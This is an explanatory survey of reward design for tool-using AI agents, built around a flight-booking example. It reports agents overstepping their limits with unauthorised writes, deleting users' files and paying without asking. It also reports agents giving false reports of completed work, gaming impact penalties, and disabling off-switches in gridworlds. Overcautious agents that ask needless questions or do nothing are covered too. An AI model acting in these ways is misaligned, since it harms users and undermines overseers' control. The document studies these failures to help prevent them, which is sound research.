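Most of the difficulty is in comparing the final database with that of a reference run. The strictest version, used in the airline tasks from the successor to *τ-bench*, requires an exact match. This catches every extra change, including ones nobody anticipated, but it also rejects harmless differences. If the user would take any Saturday flight and the reference run booked the one at 9 a.m., an agent that books the one at 11 a.m. fails. The method therefore suits tasks with a single right outcome.

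A looser version tests a list of goal conditions, such as "the flight is on Saturday", and accepts any end state that meets them, whatever else has changed. A developer can add tests for unwanted changes. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes how the test suite AppWorld does this. The agent's code runs against nine simulated apps, and unit tests then check the final database for the requested result and for unintended changes. In the flight example, comparing the overreaching agent's end state with the snapshot would show that both the flight and room records had changed, although the task required only the flight change.

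Comparing end states can also miss side effects, so a thorough reward uses the log of tool calls as well. An agent might cancel the room, notice its mistake and book the same room again. The records would then look untouched, although the hotel may have charged a fee, and only the log would show what happened. The comparison is still needed because some side effects don't appear in the log. If the flight and room belong to a package, the travel company's system might cancel the room automatically when the flight moves. The log would contain just the call that the user asked for, and only the comparison of states would show the loss.

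### Separating the goal from the permission

A test for unintended changes needs a definition of the intended ones. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines them in SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of goal conditions, which describe the result the user wants, and an authorisation set, which lists the changes the request permits.

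The scoring program turns each successful change, or write, into a short record of the tool, the action, the object, the fields that changed and whether anyone outside the workspace can see it. The unauthorised writes are then

U = W ∖ (A ∪ B)

Here W is the set of writes the agent made, A is the authorisation set, B is a small allowance for bookkeeping, and ∖ means "leaving out". The allowance only lets an agent that replies to, forwards or files a message also mark it as read. The program tests the goal by replaying the writes on a copy of the starting state. The scoring doesn't use a language model.

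In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's urgent complaint about a software timeout. The authorisation set contains only a reply to that email. Another tool contains an open support ticket about the same complaint. Four of the 11 models tested replied to the client and then commented on the ticket, and a goal check would still give them full marks.

An authorisation set lists the changes the agent may make and forbids all others. Leaving something off the list therefore makes the agent too cautious, whereas in the vase example an omission left the vase unprotected. The list is also far shorter than a list of everything to protect, with only one entry for "move my Friday flight to Saturday".

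SABENCH sets four kinds of trap:

| Trap | Request | What makes it risky | Unauthorised write | Share of runs with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan | Alice sent two emails with that subject | Forwarding one without asking which | 38.8% |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request for a packet | An older or look-alike email is also in the inbox | Replying to the wrong email | 7.8% |
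| Cascade | Move a review meeting to 11 a.m. | People outside the company are attending | Sending them invitations nobody asked for | 6.5% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer about an outage | A linked internal ticket exists | Also commenting on the ticket | 11.0% |

The cancelled hotel room would count as overreach.

### How much a goal check misses

SABENCH tested each of 11 models once on every task, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agent made at least one unauthorised write in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal.

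The second figure overstates how often a goal check would miss an unauthorised write. Ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions, because the agent should ask a question before changing anything. The program treats an empty list of conditions as met, so every run on an ambiguous task counts as a success. These runs account for 192 of the 252 runs that were counted as successful but contained unauthorised writes. On the 156 tasks with goal conditions, 60 of 1,477 successful runs contained an unauthorised write. This rate of 4.1% (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%) is the better estimate of what a goal check misses.

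Another 85 runs on those tasks missed the goal and made unauthorised writes. A goal check would score these runs 0, the same as a run in which the agent did nothing, so training on that score would not favour inaction over unauthorised writes.

The 38.8% on ambiguous tasks is serious in itself, because the system prompt told every model to ask a question if the request was ambiguous. The models wrote before asking in 10.6% of ambiguous runs when the object stood alone, and in 76.1% when it belonged to something like an email thread or a recurring meeting, although the second figure comes from only eight tasks. Across all traps, the rate of unauthorised writes was about twice as high when objects depended on one another or were spread over several tools. A travel booking, with its flight, room and car, has both features.

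A model's success rate was a poor predictor of how often it made unauthorised writes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but made unauthorised writes in 23.9% and 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised writes, at 5.5%, but it asked an unnecessary question and left the work undone in 17.3% of the clear tasks, more than any other model. A developer who trains against unauthorised writes should therefore also measure unnecessary questions.

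### Permission, harm and the people who judge them

An authorisation set reflects somebody's opinion about what a request permits. To test SABENCH's sets, three people judged 106 possible writes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 of the writes, and that majority agreed with the program on 72 of them (92.3%). In all six disagreements, the program forbade a write that most of the judges would have allowed. The judges reached no clear majority on the other 28 writes, so about a quarter of the writes may have no settled answer for a reward to capture.

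SABENCH counts unauthorised writes regardless of harm, so a stray comment on an internal ticket and an email to the wrong customer each count as one. A separate label records whether outsiders could see the write. Counting only the writes they could see halves the overall rate, from 15.2% to 7.6%, but still doesn't measure how much damage those writes did.

The designers also tried to reduce unauthorised writes by changing only the prompt. On 115 of the harder tasks, they told three models to stop and ask before any write that would reach outsiders or touch something the user hadn't named. The share of runs with unauthorised writes fell by between 52% and 71%. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 18.3% to 5.2%. A milder instruction, to list all intended writes before making them, had a clear effect on only one of the three models.

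Asking first lowered the goal rate by 13 to 17 percentage points overall, and by more on clear tasks. The goal always counts as met on the 45 ambiguous tasks, so the whole drop comes from the other 70. GPT-5.4 went from completing 65 of those to completing 46. But SABENCH has no simulated user to answer questions, so an agent that asks "shall I send this?" fails the task, whereas a real user might say yes and have the job done a few seconds later. The section "Written rules and asking before acting" discusses when a question is worth that delay.

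### Rules that come with the tools

Someone has to write an authorisation set for every training task, or at least for every template that generates tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych attach rules to the tools instead, so that one declaration serves every task that uses the tool. In their simulated environment, EffectWorld, each tool has one of four effect types:

| Effect | What a call does | Examples | Rule for the agent |
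|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs | Working out the date of next Friday | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | Finding events, listing emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Moving an event, adding an item to a cart | Read the current state first |
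| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Deleting an event, sending an email, paying | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

An action's consequences determine which of the last two types it belongs to. Sending an email only adds an item to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the sender can't undo its effect once the recipient has read it.

Each tool also has a label for whether repeating a call has a further effect. Cancelling an order twice leaves it cancelled, while sending an email twice sends two emails. An agent must not repeat calls that have a further effect. Kovalenko and Redchych cite work by Li (2026) in which even frontier agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the system had delivered the request twice.

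A program replays the log and checks these rules against the declarations, without a judge model or human labels. In the flight example, it would flag the cancelled room as an unconfirmed destructive call, although nobody had listed hotel rooms as something to protect. But changing a flight usually moves money too, so the developer may declare that tool destructive. The program would then also flag the careful agent, which changed the flight without asking for confirmation. An effect type shows how serious a call is, but not whether the user asked for it. EffectWorld therefore also fails any run that changes something outside the task's goal, so it still needs a specification for each task.

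### What training on effects achieved

Kovalenko and Redchych used these checks to produce examples for a model to imitate, not as a reward for reinforcement learning, though the same program could return a reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on public examples of tool use and correct solutions to simulated office tasks. Its success rate rose from 53% to 99% on new tasks of the kinds it had trained on, and from 52% to 81% on a harder set with unfamiliar kinds of task and distracting extra tools. Across 498 of the ordinary office tasks, the original model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation, while the first trained version made none.

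They then tested whether training on examples of mistakes would help further. They built about 7,600 pairs, each with a good and a bad next turn for the same conversation. A bad turn might, for example, delete an event before the user had agreed. They applied three methods to the trained model, each lowering the probability of the bad turns in a different way. A control model received the same amount of additional training on good examples only.

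None of the three methods beat the control's success rate on the harder office tasks or on shopping tasks with tools the model had never seen. On the shopping tasks, their success rates were 12 to 21 percentage points lower than the control's. The drop was largest where correct behaviour resembled a mistake from another setting. For example, one group of bad examples showed the agent handling items one at a time when a single call would do, which resembles the correct way to put several products in a shopping cart. With the most damaging method, the success rate on that task was 30%, compared with 96% for the control.

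Although the methods brought no gain in task success, one of them reduced unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop from 24 in the control to 5. This method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to prefer the good turn to the bad one. The trained model also completed fewer tasks, so some of the reduction may have come from doing less. The result doesn't settle whether a penalty in reinforcement learning would work better, because such a penalty applies to mistakes the agent makes itself, whereas most of these bad turns came from rules that altered correct solutions.

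Training on the office tasks removed unconfirmed destructive calls there but made them more common in the shopping tasks. Qwen3-4B made 7 such calls in 547 shopping tasks before training and between 24 and 37 afterward, depending on the training data. When users wanted to buy something, the trained versions paid without asking in about half the tasks or more. Three other small models showed the same pattern, going from 1 or 2 unconfirmed calls each to 45, 6 and 39.

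Kovalenko and Redchych think the models learned to confirm before calling particular tools, rather than before destructive calls in general, because they were shown the tools' names, descriptions and parameters but not their effect types. A further experiment weakly supports this explanation. With the effect types written into the tool descriptions and the office tools renamed in a third of the simulated examples, unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19. The Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools, already lets providers mark their tools as read-only or destructive. This is a reason to test a travel agent with tools from outside its training, since an agent that always confirms before calling "cancel_booking" may not do so before calling "release_room".

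All four models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial assistants, and larger models may generalise better.

### Rewarding a coding agent for leaving users' edits alone

OpenAI has used one narrow reward of this kind in its coding agent, Codex, which works on files that the user may be editing at the same time. An instruction like "clean the folder" can lead to commands that permanently delete work, and OpenAI noticed that its agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while they worked.

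OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent received a positive reward if it finished without reverting those edits. OpenAI also instructed the command-line version of Codex to clarify conflicts with the user before continuing.

This reward works like an authorisation set with most of the entries missing. It protects only the user's edits and leaves everything else to the other rewards. In training, the simulator has an exact record of the user's edits, so a program can check whether they survived.

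OpenAI built a new test to measure the effect and has reported it for later models too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long piece of work and leave the user's changes intact. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the scores for four models, all out of 1:

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
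|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

With the new reward, the model scored 0.88 on the original test, up from 0.76, but did worse than its predecessor on the harder test. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop, but the reward never required the agent to distinguish its own edits from the user's during a clean-up. Scores on the harder test rose only after OpenAI trained for that situation directly, and even GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in more than 40% of cases.

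GPT-5.5 also shows why a developer should look beyond the test that matches the reward. It has the best score in every column, but OpenAI found a related fault when it replayed parts of its employees' coding sessions with the new model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own and to ignore users' limits on code changes. Nearly all the misbehaviour in that comparison was of low severity.

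OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested and released the previous models with extra prompts that urged caution, so the reward may not account for the whole rise from 0.76 to 0.88. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' work even without those prompts. The largest model in that family, Sol, scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same table.

The same card also includes a stricter measure, which requires the agent to complete the task and avoid overwriting the user's data. Both models scored 0.44. In half or nearly half of the cases that counted as "avoidance", the agent left the user's data alone but did not do the job correctly. An agent that never touched a file would score 1 for avoidance and 0 for the combined measure, so the combined measure is safer to reward.

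Sol's weaknesses also affected users. For example, it deleted some people's files while running with full access to their computers; "Testing the reward before and after release" covers such incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did much better than Sol on a broader test with email, messaging, sales and project-management software. The tasks are designed to invite mistakes, with unclear instructions and similar-looking items, but each can be done safely. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When the models also received a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Travel agents make payments routinely, and unauthorised payments remained among Astra's most common failures, at 4.3% even with the policy.

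OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to changes throughout its training, from the data to the grading, so these figures don't show how much any single reward contributed.

### The flight example under an authorisation penalty

Suppose the travel agent's developer writes an authorisation set with one entry, moving the flight to Saturday, and uses this reward:

reward = goal − w × number of unauthorised writes

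The goal term is 1 if the flight is on Saturday and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of each unauthorised write.

| Behaviour | Goal | Unauthorised writes | Reward with w = 0.5 | Reward with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overreaching | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| False | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful agent now scores higher than the overreaching one at any positive weight, which it did not do under either the user's rating in the chat or the goal-only check. The program penalises the cancellation because nobody asked for it, and so needs no information about the colleague.

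The size of the weight matters when the careful behaviour is rare. With w = 0.5, the average of the four rewards is 0.375, so training at first makes overreaching more common. Overreaching becomes less common only once the careful behaviour has raised the average above 0.5. If the model never tries the careful behaviour, it learns to overreach. With w = 2, training discourages overreaching from the start, but a model that never finds the careful behaviour learns to do nothing. At w = 1, a moved flight with a cancelled room earns the same reward as no change. A developer can therefore choose the weight by considering which of those two outcomes the user would prefer.

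A single weight also penalises all unauthorised writes equally, so the agent would lose as much for adding a note to the booking as for cancelling the room. The weight could instead depend on the effect type, such as 2 for an unauthorised destructive call and 0.2 for an easily reversed change. The agent would then lose little for moving the airport car to Saturday, a change the user would probably welcome but that isn't in the authorisation set. The impact penalties in "Penalising side effects that nobody listed" are meant to work without such a set.

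At both weights, the false agent ties with the passive one because it changed no records. But unlike the passive agent's user, the false agent's user doesn't know that they still have to phone the airline. To separate the two agents, the scorer has to compare what the agent told the user with the log. A judge model that sees both can do this, because the message claims a change and the log contains no call that made it. OpenAI tests its coding agents for similar false reports and found them four times as common in GPT-5.6 Sol as in GPT-6 Astra when both models reasoned at full effort. If the travel agent's developer subtracted 1 for any claim that the log contradicts, the false agent would get −1 and the passive agent would stay at 0.

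## Penalising side effects that nobody listed

Authorisation sets differ from task to task, but an impact penalty applies one general rule to all of them: the agent loses reward in proportion to how much it changes, whatever the change is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the reward at each step as

task reward − w × d(current state, baseline state)

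The baseline is the state against which the rule measures change, d is the measure, and w is the weight of the penalty. The weight has to separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that would break a vase by taking the shortest path across a room with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Walking around the vase takes only a little longer, so a small penalty is enough to make the agent do it, and that penalty shouldn't outweigh the reward for the omelette.

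### The flight example with a penalty per changed booking

The simplest measure counts the bookings that differ from how they stood when the chat began.

| Behaviour | Goal | Changed bookings | Reward | With w = 0.5 | With w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 1 − w | 0.5 | 0 |
| Overreaching | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2w | 0 | −1 |
| False | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

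The careful agent scores higher than the overreaching one at any positive weight, even though nobody has mentioned hotel rooms. But the penalty also applies to the change the user asked for. At a weight of 1, the careful agent does no better than the passive one, and above that the best policy is to do nothing.

This makes it hard to find one weight for all requests. If the model starts by trying the four behaviours equally often, training discourages overreaching from the outset only when w is above 0.4. But moving another user's whole trip, with a flight, a room, a car and a dinner, takes four changes and earns 1 − 4w, so the agent does better by refusing when w is above 0.25. The designer could exempt the changes that a request requires, but identifying them would again require the authorisation set.

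### Choosing a baseline

The table measures change from the starting state. This works if the agent is the only source of change, but other people are usually changing things too. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer and the agent has a job to do elsewhere in the room. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent penalised for change from the starting state can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Likewise, if the user's partner cancels a dinner reservation while the travel agent is working, the agent has a reason to book it again.

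The second option compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. This option causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. In another grid, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty.

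The travel agent could undo its own work in the same way if it received the goal reward as soon as the flight moved. With a penalty of 0.1 for each turn in which the booking differs from the baseline, and five turns left in the chat, the agent loses 0.5 by leaving the flight on Saturday but only 0.1 by moving it back to Friday after one turn.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised once for moving the vase, and breaking it later does not reduce the penalty. But this stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual fix is to simulate the future from the state after the action and from the state after doing nothing, with the agent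 inactive in each, and compare the results.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where that repair fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalised for the vase at that point. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. A travel agent could get into the same position by telling a hotel to release a room unless it hears otherwise by six o'clock. For this reason, the 2020 paper returns to comparing outcomes with inaction from the start.

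Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for measuring side effects. If the agent is driving along a winding road, inaction at any moment leads to a crash. An agent judged against that crash would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose the world contains only the flight, which is on Friday or Saturday, and the room, which is booked or cancelled. That gives four states. The agent can move the flight between the two days, but the hotel is full, so nobody can rebook the room after a cancellation.

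An early measure checks only whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It gives the full penalty of 1 for any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. If the airline didn't allow the flight to be moved back either, the careful and overreaching agents would both get a penalty of 1. Once an agent had moved the flight, cancelling the room would add no further penalty.

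Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, averages the loss of access over all states:

d = (1 / number of states) × Σₛ max( R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0 )

R(x, s) is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to s, and it is 0 if the agent can't get there. With γ = 1, R is 1 for every state the agent can reach. The agent can reach all four states from the starting state and still can after moving the flight, so the careful agent gets no penalty. After the cancellation, it can't reach either state with a booked room, so the overreaching agent gets a penalty of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, states that take more steps to reach count for less, and the penalties are about 0.05 for the careful agent and 0.48 for the overreaching one.

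This is a clear improvement on counting bookings, because the careful agent receives little or no penalty for the change the user wanted. But the result depends on the hotel being full. If the agent could rebook the room in one step, both agents would receive the same penalty (0 with γ = 1 and 0.0475 with γ = 0.9), even though the colleague would still arrive on Friday to find no room.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could still expect to earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The reward is

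R(s, a) − w × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The travel agent's penalty could use three auxiliary goals. Cancelling the room lowers the attainable value of "a guest sleeps in the Friday room" from 0.9 to 0 and leaves "the user arrives on Saturday" at 0.8. The refund raises "the user gets a better seat" from 0.3 to 0.5. The absolute changes add up to 1.1 and the values under inaction add up to 2, so the penalty is (1.1/2)w = 0.55w.

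The better seat adds to the penalty even though it is a gain. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because of cases like shutdown. An agent that expects people to switch it off can preserve its options by disabling the switch, which is a large gain compared with being off. A penalty only on losses would not discourage the agent from disabling the switch.

The 2020 paper of Krakovna and colleagues starts from a reason why side effects matter, which is that somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. The agent gets a bonus for leaving such future tasks possible. Leaving out some details of timing, the bonus in a predictable world is

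w × Σᵢ F(i) × γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to bring about state i. To reach i, the agent would need nᵢ steps from the state its actions produced and nᵢ′ steps from the state inaction would have produced. With the full hotel, four equally likely tasks and γ = 1, the careful agent gets w and the overreaching agent gets w/2. The maximum in the exponent removes any credit for keeping a task possible that would have become impossible anyway. Without the maximum, the agent in the restaurant would again take the customer's sushi. In predictable worlds, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

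### What the gridworld experiments found

From 2018 to 2022, researchers tested these ideas mostly in worlds of a few dozen squares, each built to expose one fault. In the 2018 experiments, agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility removed the sushi when the baseline was the starting state. When the baseline was inaction from the start, agents put the vase back on the belt under most versions of the penalty. Agents using the older measure pushed a box into a corner it couldn't be moved out of, whatever the baseline. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with the stepwise baseline avoided all three faults.

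Turner and colleagues found that five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects in their test worlds, even though none of the goals described the side effect. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve many others. But the version of the agent that learned without a model of its world disabled its off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead.

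The 2020 experiments counted unwanted acts per episode. In the last two worlds, the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places from which they can't be moved.

| Addition to the task reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Two boxes stuck | Three boxes stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
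| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle three but still left about one stuck per episode. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) report in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* that attainable utility preservation later worked in larger simulated environments with a single auxiliary goal. None of these environments, including the box worlds, had anyone for the agent to talk to.

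### Impact as a change in what people can do

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues measure distance by what remains achievable rather than by the amount of physical change, which they argue is the wrong measure. Spilt paint matters because it gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and broken factory equipment matters because it stops people from making things. Turner and colleagues consider limits on changes to features of the world a less direct approach.

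This view challenges the assumption behind rewards over the world state, which is that harm is a feature of the state. A colleague without a room on Friday is in the same position whether the agent cancelled the booking or nobody ever made one. The harm is the difference between what the colleague can do now and what they could otherwise have done, so no single state contains it. The cancellation also changes the same database entry whether or not anyone was going to sleep in the room.

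However, the penalty in *Conservative Agency* uses the agent's own abilities to stand in for everyone's. An agent that can rebook a room in a second has lost very little, while a person at a reception desk late on Friday night has lost a lot. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measure the effect on others directly. In their basic setting, the agent finishes its task and other people then act in the world it leaves behind. In one version, the agent's final reward, leaving out discounting, is

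α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ P(V) × min( V(end), V(start) )

Each V is a guess about what somebody could gain from a given state, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own task and to other people. With α₂ = 0, the agent ignores everyone else. Because of the minimum, the agent loses reward for making people worse off but gains none for making them better off than they were. Other versions reward active help, or consider only the person who would be worst off.

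Suppose the designer has never heard of the colleague but estimates a 10% chance that somebody else is relying on a traveller's room. That person gains 1 if the room is there and 0 if it isn't. The agent's penalty for cancelling is then 0.1 with α₂ = 1 and 0.5 with α₂ = 5. This approach replaces the list of things to protect with guesses about people and what they want. The advantage is that guesses can cover people the designer has never heard of, but someone still has to make them.

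Helping one person can reduce another's control over what happens. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in random 5 × 5 grids with movable boxes. They measured the bystander's empowerment, which is roughly how much the bystander's own actions affect what happens next. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, assistants trained to help the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts. The assistants at both ends of this range could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The 96% figure is for an assistant that worked out the user's goal and pursued it, and the 27% figure is for one that tried to increase the user's empowerment.

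Yang and colleagues also explain why relative reachability and attainable utility can miss this kind of loss. A state may remain reachable only because someone else can bring it about. If the travel agent kept the room but told the hotel to admit guests only with the agent's approval, the room would still be available, but the colleague could no longer get in without help.

The choice of baseline affects how many cases count as disempowerment. In some layouts, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner and the assistant never moves the box that blocks the way. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes free the bystander. It would count as no impact if the baseline were an assistant that does nothing.

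Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective increased that empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a way to combine the power of many people into one objective. It measures power using a model of human behaviour that can include what people know about the agent's actions. This matters for conversation because a person's power depends partly on what they believe.

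### Leaving people misinformed

An epistemic side effect changes what someone knows or believes, such as by giving them a false belief or revealing a secret to them. A penalty based only on records does not capture these effects.

The formula in *Be Considerate* can cover such effects if the state includes people's beliefs and V measures what they would actually do given those beliefs. Suppose that before the chat the user has an 80% chance of phoning the airline and moving the flight, which is worth 1 to them, so V is 0.8. The passive agent's reply leaves that chance unchanged, so the agent loses nothing. After the false agent's reply, the user sees no need to phone and V falls to 0. With α₂ = 1, the false agent now earns 0.8 less than the passive one, although both left the bookings alone.

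This works only if V describes what the user will do. If V measured what the user could do in principle, the lie would not be penalised, because the user could still pick up the phone. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both assume the best possible choices from each state onwards, so replacing the agent's abilities with the user's would not alone fix them.

If the agent leaks a secret, such as by telling the airline that the user is flying to a job interview, nobody can make the airline's staff forget it. A reachability penalty would catch this if the state space included what people know. But it would also penalise telling the user the new departure time, which they can't forget either and which the agent is supposed to tell them. The measure can only distinguish knowledge that helps people from knowledge that harms them by guessing what people want. Path-specific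 objectives avoid this problem by giving no credit for any effect on the user's mind. A penalty for lowering V allows the agent to give the passport warning.

### When the true task arrives late

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli offer a reason for impact penalties that doesn't depend on intuitions about vases. In their delayed-specification game, a person knows the true reward function and the agent doesn't. At each step, there is a probability p that the person reveals it. Until then, the agent should act as if its reward in state s were

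(1 − p) × average reward in s + p × average of the best value achievable from s

Both averages are over the reward functions the agent considers possible. The first term represents the request as the agent understands it, and the second represents the agent's ability to do whatever the person turns out to have wanted.

Suppose the travel agent knows that the flight should move, and thinks the user is equally likely to say "keep the room" or "cancel the room" later. While the room is booked, the agent can satisfy either instruction, so the second average is 1. If the agent cancels the room and the hotel is full, it can satisfy only "cancel the room", so the average is 0.5. With p = 0.5, the careful agent's reward is 1 and the overreaching agent's is 0.75.

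Dividing the formula by 1 − p gives a task reward plus a term with weight p / (1 − p). That weight is about 0.11 for p = 0.1, 1 for p = 0.5 and 9 for p = 0.9, so the agent should be more cautious the sooner it expects to hear more. Turner and colleagues say the weight goes to infinity as p approaches 0, but in their own formula it goes to 0.

The game fits a conversation fairly well because users often reveal what they want one message at a time. However, it leaves out asking questions, which is the most useful thing a conversational agent can do. In the game, the agent cannot learn about the reward function before the person reveals it. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that maximises its own future options may try to stop people from correcting it.

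### Obstacles for an agent that talks

The first obstacle is the number of states. With 500 recorded facts that can each be true or false, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ states, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, before counting anyone's beliefs. Krakovna and colleagues said in 2018 that the exact form of relative reachability was impractical beyond gridworlds, because it compares every state with every other. A program could instead use the declarations that Kovalenko and Redchych attach to each tool in their environment, which list its effect type and the resources it reads and writes, such as a single calendar event. Counting the resources written, weighted by whether anyone can undo the change, would give a crude measure of impact that takes little computation. Real tools rarely come with such detailed declarations. A census of 98,291 registered tools, which Kovalenko and Redchych cite, found that annotations were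 common but too coarse to show what a call does.

What counts as inaction is also unclear for an agent that has just received a question. It could stay silent, refuse, or give the passive agent's reply, "please phone the airline". If the agent stays silent, the user may wait, and the flight stays on Friday. If it gives the passive reply, the user may phone, and the flight moves to Saturday. A designer who takes silence as the baseline therefore penalises the careful agent for moving the flight. With the passive reply as the baseline, the careful agent may receive no penalty, because the user would have brought about the same change.

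Another difficulty is that a popular assistant runs in many conversations at once, but the penalty covers only one. Suppose a Saturday flight has 60 free seats and 60 copies of the agent each move one user onto it. Compared with its own inaction, only the last copy to book stops other travellers from getting a seat, even though all 60 contributed equally to filling the plane. Shared effects such as rising fares, or a false belief that spreads among users, are even harder to assign to a single conversation.

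Developers also have to choose the penalty's weight. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty in each world and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. A developer with such a measure could train on it directly. Their 2020 rule is more realistic. It uses the largest weight at which the agent still completes its task, but that weight depends on the task. In the earlier example, a weight low enough for the user who wants to move a whole trip is too low to discourage overreaching from the start.

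### Penalties on language-model agents

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a language-model agent with relative reachability or attainable utility preservation, though some recent methods use parts of these ideas.

Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, trained two small open models with a reward that falls with every unrequested change from the starting state. Their system first runs a sequence of tools in a simulated environment, records the resulting changes as the target, and then generates a request to match. The main part of the reward is

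correct required changes / (required changes + U)

where U counts the unrequested changes, and a deleted record counts once for each field it contained. In the flight example, the careful agent gets 1 and the passive agent 0. If the overreaching agent deletes a hotel record with six fields, it gets 1/7, or about 0.14. If it only changes the record's status to "cancelled", it gets 0.5. The careful agent pays nothing for the requested change, so the problem with the weight disappears. But overreaching always earns more than doing nothing, however much damage it does.

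Reinforcement learning raised average success on the successor to *τ-bench* from 85.3% to 91.2% for the smaller model and from 90.6% to 91.7% for the larger one. Fei and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed to these gains. *StateForge* also illustrates the weakness of a starting-state baseline. Some of the example conversations include a disturbance, such as another process overwriting a finished update, and the agent has to repair it before the example counts as a success. Repairing the disturbance is sensible when it is a fault. But if the user had changed their mind and made the change in another window, the repair would undo their work, much as OpenAI's coding agents reverted edits that people had made alongside them.

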